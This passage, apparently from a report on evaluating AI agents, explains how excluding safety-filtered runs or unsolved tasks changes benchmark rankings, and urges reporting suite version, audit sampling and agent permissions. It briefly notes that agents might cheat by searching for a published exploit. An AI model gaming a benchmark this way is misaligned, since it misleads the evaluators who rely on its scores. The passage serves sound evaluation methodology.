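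Excluding runs can move a model from last place to first. Wan and colleagues left one leading model out of their ranking because its developer's safety filter had blocked 87.8% of its runs. It passed 90.9% of the remaining runs, which would have put it first, ahead of the top-ranked model's 89.0%. If the blocked runs had counted as fails, it would have scored about 11% and come last. Wan and colleagues also publish their results with and without the tasks that no model passed. Excluding those tasks raises the average pass rate on multi-step tasks from 77.0% to 83.7% but doesn't change the order of the models.

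The report should also state the suite's version, how the audit chose its transcripts, and what the agents were allowed to do. Hamin and Edelman recommend agreeing on these permissions for each benchmark, because laboratories may differ on whether searching for a published exploit counts as cheating.

Few benchmarks report this much. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten, including Cybench, and found that eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation and none met every item on reporting. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing scientific research, reports more. It goes through the checklist's three parts in turn and names its main gap, the lack of results from human researchers for comparison.
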